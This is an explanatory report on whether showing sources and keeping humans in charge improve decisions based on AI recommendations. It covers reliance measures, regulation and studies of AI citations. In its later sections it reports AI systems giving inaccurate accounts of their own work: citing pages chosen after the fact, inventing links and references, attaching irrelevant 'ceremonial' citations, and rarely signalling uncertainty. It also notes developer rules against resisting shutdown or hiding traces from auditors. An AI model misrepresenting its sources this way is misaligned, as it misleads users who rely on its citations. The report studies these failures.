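# Showing Sources and Keeping Humans in Charge: Do These Safeguards Improve Judgement of AI Recommendations?

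## What are the two safeguards, and how can we tell whether they work?

An AI recommendation is any output of an AI system that a person can accept, change or reject before acting on it. For example, a doctor types a patient's symptoms and test results into a system, which suggests a diagnosis and lists three links to medical articles beneath it. Nothing goes into the patient's record until the doctor accepts the diagnosis or enters a different one. The term covers advice of every kind, from a chatbot's answer to a tax question to a precedent that a legal research tool suggests to a lawyer.

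Such systems are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. The doctor has two safeguards against that. One is source attribution, showing the documents that supposedly support a recommendation, usually as links or numbered citations. The other is human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can intervene, override it or stop it. Many systems come with both, on the assumption that they help the person decide better. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as working.

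### Who decides, and with what

Human oversight comes in stronger and weaker forms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one person who watches the system at work, judges its decisions and can step in. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending or disregarding an output as ways to step in.

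The doctor also has the final say, so nothing happens until she has accepted or changed the recommendation. This is one kind of "human-in-the-loop" arrangement. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the attack. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The difference matters when the person does nothing. If the doctor is called away, the wrong diagnosis stays on her screen without taking effect, but if a hospital lets software sort scans by urgency while a supervisor monitors it, a wrong ranking takes effect unless the supervisor notices it in time.

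Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' association IEEE, also applies the term to people who label data while a model is being trained. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* adds "human-in-command" to the other two. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a study of AI in the US Department of Defense, argues that the loop vocabulary suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That may well be true of a military network with many interacting parts, but the distinction is still useful when one person is responding to one recommendation.

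The two safeguards also depend on each other. Listing three articles beneath a wrong diagnosis does not correct it unless somebody reads them and acts. And a person who has the final say but nothing to check the diagnosis against can draw only on what she already knows. That may be enough for a specialist who has seen the disease a hundred times, but a junior doctor on a night shift is close to guessing whether to agree. Sources are meant to let the person deciding check the recommendation in the time she has.

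*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots, warns in its ethics note that an interface that demands constant checking burdens its users, while one that merely signals that an answer rests on documents may reassure them falsely. A row of links can help users check an answer or make checking seem unnecessary, and the screen looks the same in both cases.

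### From doubt to correction

If the suggested diagnosis is wrong, the sources help correct it only if the doctor doubts the suggestion, checks it, finds the error and changes her decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these steps in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people deal with plausible but false answers from AI systems, using the terms skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources, and it has two layers, because a person can attempt the check without detecting the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision.

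According to Blanchard and colleagues, people can come to doubt an answer in two ways. They may notice something odd in it, such as a suggested disease that hardly ever occurs at the patient's age. Or they may know that a certain kind of content, such as drug doses or citations, tends to be wrong, and so examine it more closely even when the answer seems sensible. The second way matters because many false answers contain nothing odd to notice.

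Each step can happen without the next. The doctor may feel uneasy but accept the diagnosis anyway because the waiting room is full. She may open an article, see the name of the disease and overlook that the study covered only children. She may even find contrary evidence but give it too little weight because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. People also sometimes skip steps and reject an answer on instinct, without identifying a particular error. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis this way doesn't tell the doctor what the right one is.

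The rates multiply because each step applies only to the cases that passed the previous one. In an example with invented percentages, people check 10% of 1,000 wrong recommendations, which is 100. They find the error in 70% of those, which is 70, and make the right decision in 90% of the cases where they found it, which is 63. They therefore correct about 6% of the errors, even though two of the three rates are fairly high.

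The same arithmetic shows where an improvement would pay. Sources so clear that every checker found the error would lift the total from 6.3% to 9%. Persuading people to check twice as often, with the sources left as they were, would lift it to 12.6%. (This assumes that the additional checks succeed as often as the first ones. People probably begin with the answers that look most suspicious, so the real gain could be smaller.)

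Researchers seldom observe the whole chain. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Many of these experiments try to prompt doubt or checking, for instance with citations or a warning, but record only people's final decisions. If people followed fewer wrong answers, they might have checked successfully, or they might have become more distrustful in general and rejected right answers too. If nothing changed, people may not have opened the sources or may have misread them, and these problems need different remedies.

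### Trusting, following and being right

Three outcomes are easy to confuse: whether people trust the advice, whether they follow it, and whether their final decision is right. Trust is a person's belief that the advice is accurate, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. They measure reliance by whether the person's decision follows the advice, whether or not the person claims to trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that the two can differ. Someone may have to depend on a system they distrust. A high trust rating may mean only that the system tends to agree with the person giving the rating.

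Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. They add that the literature has not settled on one meaning. Raees and Papangelis found the same lack of agreement three years later. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed compared only the final decision with the correctness of the advice. Another ten also recorded the person's initial judgement, and counted reliance as appropriate only when the advice differed from that judgement. If a doctor had already reached the right diagnosis before the system confirmed it, the first method would count this as appropriate reliance, while the second would exclude the case because the advice changed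 nothing.

How often people follow an AI does not show whether they decide well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows how far the two measures can differ. If an AI is right on eight of twelve loan applications, a person who follows it on eight could get all twelve decisions right or only four. She gets all twelve right if she follows the eight correct recommendations and overrules the other four. She gets four right if she follows all four wrong recommendations and only four of the correct ones. She follows the AI 66.7% of the time in both cases, but her accuracy is 100% in the first and 33.3% in the second.

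In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney studied a version of this problem in recommender systems, the software that suggests books and films. They asked whether an explanation helps users predict how much they will like an item or only makes them accept it. People rated a book from the explanation alone, then again after looking at the book itself. Matching ratings meant the explanation had informed the reader, while a higher first rating meant it had only promoted the book. We can likewise ask whether a list of sources under a diagnosis helps readers judge the diagnosis or only makes them accept it.

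### A yardstick for review

The EDPS calls oversight effective only when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, a short formula captures this. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let k be the probability that the person keeps a recommendation when it is right, and c the probability that she corrects it when it is wrong, which means replacing it with the right decision. Then

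final accuracy = pk + (1 − p)c

The first term counts right advice that survives the review, and the second counts wrong advice that the review repairs. Accepting everything without looking would give an accuracy of p. Review does better than that only if

(1 − p)c > p(1 − k)

In words, the person must correct more errors than she introduces. This is harder than it sounds when the AI is usually right, because she has far more opportunities to spoil a good answer than to fix a bad one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time if a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors and keeps either 95% or 98% of its correct recommendations.

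| | Right advice overturned | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Reviewer with k = 0.95, c = 0.3 | 45 | 30 | 885 (88.5%) |
| Reviewer with k = 0.98, c = 0.3 | 18 | 30 | 912 (91.2%) |

Both reviewers catch the same errors, but the first rejects right advice slightly more often, which makes her review worse than none. A reviewer who corrects only 6.3% of errors, as in the earlier example, would have to keep more than 99.3% of the right advice to improve on no review. The share she must keep also rises as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors does harm unless she keeps about 99.7% of its right answers.

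An experiment with 240 people illustrates the formula with real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with the verdicts of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, and made the final decision on each. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

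Accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, lower than if participants had accepted all of the AI's advice. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to create an error as to remove one. The participants were ordinary car buyers who got no feedback on their answers. Professionals might do better, but the same calculation would apply to them.

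The breakdown also shows that participants who saw everything caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only the overall verdict, even though their accuracy was five points higher. They kept 77.4% of right advice and corrected 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 67.8% and 43.8% for the verdict-only group. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree with the AI more often, whether its advice was right or wrong, and did not help them tell the two apart. With an AI less reliable than its users, the same display could have lowered accuracy. A safeguard meant to catch errors must therefore be judged by its effect on c, with k reported alongside. The EDPS checklist suggests that organisations track both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, but the frequency of overrides means little without knowing which recommendations people overrode.

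With cars there were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong verdict automatically produced the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has dozens of others to choose from. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which deals with automatic overrides rather than human ones, divides overrides into three kinds: those that correct a wrong answer, those that replace a right answer with a wrong one, and those that replace one wrong answer with another. The change in accuracy depends only on the number of the first kind minus the number of the second. In the formula, then, c must count only corrections, because counting every rejection of a wrong answer would overstate how much the reviewer improves accuracy.

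A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI on average may still improve the results if she decides only some of the cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that giving a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if she is more accurate than the AI on those cases. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 cases but on only 60% of the hardest hundred, and the reviewer is right 75% of the time, however hard the case. Letting her decide every case would lower accuracy to 75%, but letting her decide only the hardest hundred would add 15 right decisions and raise it to 91.5%. To do this, someone has to know in advance which hundred cases those are.

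The formula also treats every error as equally bad and the reviewer's time as free. Missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and a hospital might sensibly accept a few more false alarms to avoid one miss, even if overall accuracy fell. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds costs to the comparison, for software that reads items such as the total on an invoice. The expected cost of accepting an item unseen is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. The expected cost of reviewing it is the reviewer's time plus the loss from any errors that remain. Suppose a review costs £1 and leaves 2% of items wrong. If a mistake costs £100, review saves money whenever the software's chance of being right is below 97%. If a mistake costs £20, the threshold drops to 93%, and if it costs only £1, review never saves money,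 however poor the software.

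## Who asks for these safeguards, and what do they expect of them?

Lawmakers, regulators and AI developers all ask for human review of AI recommendations, even though it can take more resources than it saves. They often expect reviewers to catch errors. Some also want someone to be accountable for the decision, or want the person affected to be heard, and those reasons could hold even where review makes the results slightly worse.

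### A doctor's check in place of a regulator's

In the United States, software that helps a doctor choose a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The maker may then need the agency's permission before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that the maker intends the software to let a health care professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. This review, which partly replaces the FDA's, is meant to keep her from relying primarily on the recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

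Congress limited the exemption to software that supports professionals, who have the training to check its recommendations, and that works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and published studies. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace, remains a device however well its recommendations are explained. So does software that gives its recommendations to patients or caregivers.

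*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets these conditions. It is guidance, not law, and makers may meet the conditions in other ways. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that the maker state what the software is for, who should use it on which patients, and what input data it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the software arrives at recommendations, what data it relies on, and how it performed in clinical validation studies. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, adds that the output should include relevant facts about the patient and show what is unknown. It also warns against information overload and says the material that matters most for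 the decision should come first.

Three links beneath a diagnosis would therefore meet only part of the recommendation. Articles about a disease help the doctor judge whether the diagnosis fits this patient, but they don't show how often the software is right. Validation results can give her some idea of that.

The FDA also considers whether the software's sources are "well-understood and accepted", a category that includes peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and textbooks. In one of its examples, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, and a professional reviews and finalises it. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for this software, but would keep overseeing it if nobody could verify that the information behind the diagnosis came from accepted sources. This criterion concerns a source's standing, and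 a respected guideline may still not support the statement attached to it.

Time is a stricter limit. According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can avoid the device rules in practice, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA draws a similar line between chronic low back pain and acute back pain after an injury. In 2022 it applied this limit under a different condition, about supporting a professional's judgement. Faruq and Deoras now place it under independent review, which makes the reasoning clearer, since a source does not work as a safeguard if nobody has time to read it.

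They also expect time pressure to increase automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt her. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. The concern could still be correct despite this thin support, and later experiments have tested directly whether reviewers miss errors.

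The FDA relaxed another limit in the same revision. As Cooley explains, the 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now tolerates a single one if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor given a list has to choose, but she can accept a single suggestion without thinking of an alternative, so the change relies more on her review. Yet the condition about review concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so in principle a product can meet it even if no doctor ever opens the supporting material.

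### Europe: being able to intervene, and really deciding

The Cures Act can exempt software from regulation if it allows independent review, whereas the EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as a requirement for the systems it classes as "high-risk". These include many of the systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

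Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. The legislators seem to have assumed that people who know about the bias can resist it. This is doubtful, because a doctor may know that she tends to agree with the software and still have no idea which of its suggestions are wrong.

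The legislators asked for more than awareness when systems identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 30% do when both make the same mistakes.

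None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm VdA says Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products or serving as their safety components.

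Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

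A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every output and calling the decisions human. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ruled this out. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a negative assessment. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency described its scoring only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its business partners made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the question had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.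 The Court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of their score, because the agency would not owe them one and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

So a decision can be human in name only, even when a person formally makes it. But following the score almost every time does not prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would do the same if the score were nearly always right. The Court, however, was trying to make sure that somebody owed the applicant an answer, and the quality of the score hardly matters for that. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, it added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

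### What developers ask of their models

AI developers also write rules for their own models. They shape advice before any reviewer sees it.

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines, which are defaults that the context of a conversation can override. Another rule is to provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order makes sense if users rely less on hedged answers, because a hedge may then protect them from a wrong answer but may also put them off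 a right one.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how likely it is to be right. When Claude helps a journalist, it should source and fact-check as an exemplary journalist would. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic does not expect people to verify everything. They can rely on a source without checking, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the source is. This resembles appropriate reliance, except that people judge the source as a whole and not each answer, so they will still follow the occasional wrong one.

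Microsoft followed in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company had not trained its current models on the draft. It intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under the draft, models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can switch these requirements off.

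The company is also developing tests to go with the code. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes scenarios that test whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user, and whether it avoids unsupported causal claims and false reassurance. Models should also discourage excessive dependence. Microsoft acknowledges that many of the behaviours it wants can conflict. For example, a user who asks for a straight answer about whether to have an operation may find a model's refusal to decide for her respectful or unhelpful.

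ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. That can mean two things. Being able to stop a model protects people from a system that goes wrong, but the person who stops it may be an engineer who knows nothing about the user's question. Leaving the user in control protects her choice, even if the model works perfectly. Neither makes her more likely to choose well. Rules about uncertainty and unsupported claims come closer to doing that, though whether links appear beneath an answer depends largely on the product built around the model.

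### Four aims that can come apart

Together, these rules and the two safeguards serve at least four aims: accurate decisions, somebody who is accountable for them, respect for the person affected, and credit for the authors whose work a system uses. Each aim requires something different from the safeguards.

| Aim | What the sources must do | What the person with the final say must do |
|---|---|---|
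| Accuracy | Back the statement, in a form she can check in the time she has | Correct more errors than she introduces |
| Accountability | Leave a record of what the recommendation rested on | Have the power to change the decision, and answer for it |
| Dignity and autonomy | Give the person affected something she can understand and dispute | Hear that person and respond, or leave the choice to her |
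| Credit to authors | Name the works that the system actually used | Nothing in particular |

Crediting authors and giving readers accurate answers are separate aims, and a link can easily serve one without the other. If a chatbot repeats a journalist's mistake and links to her article, it credits her but misinforms the reader. A system may also write an answer from what it learned in training and then link to a textbook that happens to confirm it. The link helps the reader check the answer, but it credits an author whose book the system may never have used. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This helps copyright holders, but it isn't meant for checking answers and doesn't tell a user where a particular answer came from.

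A safeguard can also provide accountability without improving accuracy. A doctor's signature shows a patient or a court whom to ask, even if the doctor had forty seconds for the case and no access to the evidence. The signature then probably prevents few errors, and the doctor may take the blame for mistakes they could hardly have avoided. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, criticises oversight rules partly for shifting responsibility in this way.

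Another argument for human decisions does not depend on accuracy. Even if software decided loan applications as accurately as a bank's staff, many people would still object to being refused by it. An applicant can tell a member of staff that she missed payments because she was in hospital, and that person has to consider whether this matters and give her a reason. Sometimes her explanation changes the result, and in those cases the argument is about accuracy after all. But even when the refusal stands, the bank has treated her as someone to whom it owes reasons. The GDPR rights to express a view and contest a decision fit this argument well, because people can use them whether or not the decision was wrong.

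Other choices need a human because they belong to a particular person. When a patient chooses between a longer life with heavy treatment and a shorter one at home, there is no separate right answer against which to score her choice. Software might predict it correctly 95% of the time, but if the software chose for her, the choice would no longer be hers. For sentencing or deportation, the argument is more political, namely that power over people should lie with officials whom others can question, appeal against and remove.

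But giving all 1,000 decisions to the weaker reviewer of the earlier example (75% right, against the software's 90%) would mean 150 more wrong ones, and the people who suffer from those also deserve respect. A right to human review on request would add far fewer errors. If 50 people use it and their cases are typical, seven or eight more decisions will be wrong. There may be no increase at all, since people with a wrong decision have the most reason to ask. The reviewer still has to consider each case properly. An official who approves whatever appears on her screen has not heard anybody, so dignity cannot justify her role, even if she does no harm.

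## How does an AI system attach sources, and do they support what it says?

The AI system could have produced the three links beneath the diagnosis it suggested to the doctor in different ways, each allowing different errors, and she cannot tell from the screen which one it used. It may have found the articles first and written its answer from them, or written the answer first and then looked for matching articles. It may also have generated the references without searching, in the same way as the rest of its text.

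### Three ways to produce a citation

Most of the systems that researchers study search for sources before writing an answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the web or a document collection for passages relevant to the question. It gives the best ones to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer and marks which passage supports which statement. In a typical example, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) divided Wikipedia into short passages, fetched 30 for each question, re-ranked them and gave the model the top five.

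The search may rank the decisive article too low to reach the model, or return an outdated guideline, which the model may well repeat. The model can also misread a passage, combine two passages into a claim that neither contains, or attach a citation to a detail it added from memory. The links should still work, because the software can copy them from the search results.

When the answer comes first, the model writes it from memory and the software then searches for a page to match each statement. The links are again real. But if a statement is false, there may be no page that supports it, and the software may attach the closest match, even if that page only shares some words with the statement. When experts disagree, for example about a treatment, there are pages on both sides, and a search that starts from the finished claim will tend to return those that agree with it.

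A model that doesn't look up sources can still produce a plausible author, title, journal and year, because it has learned what references look like. Any of these details may be wrong. The paper may not exist, or it may be about something else. Some references to nonexistent papers have ended up in court filings.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on text generation with evidence. It counts 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training. Of the 126, 58% search before writing and 18% search afterwards. In another 20% the user supplies the documents, and in 4% the model decides as it writes when to search. These figures describe research up to February 2025, not products. The share in which the model decides when to search is probably larger now, since "deep research" tools, which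 search repeatedly and then write a long report, have become common.

### Scoring a four-sentence answer

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores for how well cited documents support the statements they are attached to. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Recall covers every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

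Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a blood pressure drug in four sentences and cites five pages, A to E.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited pages and their content | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | A: a trial showing this. B: a trial of a different drug. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It works in adults and children. | C: a trial in adults only. | No | 0 of 1 |
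| It can cause headaches and nausea. | D: headaches only. E: nausea only. | Yes, by D and E together | 2 of 2 |
| Patients can stop taking it at any time. | None | No | None to count |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. D and E each support only half of the same sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. C also gives partial support, but it doesn't count because no other citation supports the part about children.

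Either score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A system that attached a hundred pages to every sentence could have high recall and very low precision. One that kept only the citation to page A would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. The scores also treat all sentences alike. The last sentence could do the most harm if it is wrong, because a patient might act on it that evening. Yet its missing source lowers recall no more than a missing source for the drug's colour would, and does not affect precision.

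### Did the model use the page it cites?

A cited page can support a statement even if the model didn't use that page to produce it. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one about Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is both correct and faithful. If it already had the answer and chose that document because it matched, the output is identical and the citation is still correct, but Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalised. A model that looks only for a matching word may also incorrectly cite the nightlife document.

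Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote. The third condition is hard to test from outside, so they tested one of its consequences, which is that adding irrelevant material should not change which documents a model cites. They used Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. After it answered a set of questions, they took short phrases that it had supported with citations, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and asked the same questions again.

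Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random. The share was 57% when the document was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which is too strong. The figure measures how often one model cited a document with a planted phrase, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be very different. The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that context had some effect on what the model cited, and it is not unreasonable to cite a page about penguins for a claim about a penguin. Still, the planted phrase alone is not evidence for the claim, and a model that checked its sources for support should not have cited it so often.

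A reader who opens a cited page and finds the statement there has little reason to care whether the model worked from that page or added it afterwards. The difference matters more for the links she does not open. If the model worked from its sources, finding good ones behind the first two statements gives her some reason to trust the others. If it wrote from memory and added pages afterwards, she can learn little from their quality about why it gave the answer. Even after a journal withdraws an article, the model can make the same claim from memory and cite a different page. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents are often too complex for a simple check, so readers of these documents depend more on the model having used them properly.

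### Links that lead nowhere

Searching the web before answering should keep a model from inventing sources, and in an early test on medical questions it largely did. Researchers at Stanford built SourceCheckup, which splits a model's answer into individual statements and checks each against the sources given for it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes how they tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, with more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models produced a significant proportion of invalid web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not. But later SourceCheckup results showed that even models that searched first gave answers their sources did not fully support, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation.

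Access to a search engine does not guarantee working links either. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

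Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, found that the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. In Grok 3's answers to 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages, and it often invented the link even when it had identified the right article. The tools rarely signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT did so in only 15 of its 200 responses, although it misidentified 134 articles. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free versions, mainly because they declined fewer queries.

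Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the researchers ran each query only once, so 60% is not the error rate for everyday answers. The invented links are harder to excuse because these tools had live search. The most likely explanation is that the model sometimes generated a web address instead of copying one.

Invented references were a much smaller problem in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI agents. Nearly all the papers that Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited existed. A third model, GLM-5.1, still invented references, mostly registration numbers of clinical trials. Invented references are the easiest citation errors to detect, because software can test whether an address or a number leads to anything. In most of the remaining errors, the cited page exists but doesn't support the statement, which is much harder to check.

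### Real pages that do not support the statement

An early audit of AI search by Liu and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and had people check the citations. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Citation accuracy fell as the perceived usefulness of answers rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations more accurate but their answers less relevant. Readers who chose answers that seemed helpful would therefore have tended to get less accurate citations.

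Two years later, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Sourcing problems included giving no source and citing a page that did not contain the claim. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

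Gemini's figure might have been better if the researchers had not begun each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" and then linked to something else or to nothing, and 42% of its answers contained no direct link. The researchers think their request may have caused this. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they want AI companies to credit them more prominently. But many of the examples are clear enough that bias is unlikely to explain them. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The answer referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, call such additions "ceremonial citations".

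AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, reach far more people than any of these assistants. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts Google's monthly users at 2.5 billion. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the summaries cite credible sources but that nearly one in nine claims is unsupported. That sounds tolerable until one considers a whole answer. If unsupported claims occurred at random, an answer with five claims would have a more than 40% chance of containing at least one. (They probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the real figure lower.)

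Research questions are harder to answer with well-supported citations. Of the 4,649 citations to real papers in *OpenBioRQ*, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. An AI model made these judgements, and a second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact figures depend on the judge. Many papers would be expected to support a claim only in part, since nobody has solved the questions. More worryingly, the researchers did not detect that wrong papers were any more likely under poorly grounded answers than under well-grounded ones. Readers therefore can't use the general quality of an answer to guess which of its citations are bad.

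Citation scores for deep research tools vary widely with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests. On the 100 PhD-level tasks of DRBench, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks based on what people asked Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests grade different things, so the gap does not mean that real users' questions are that much harder.

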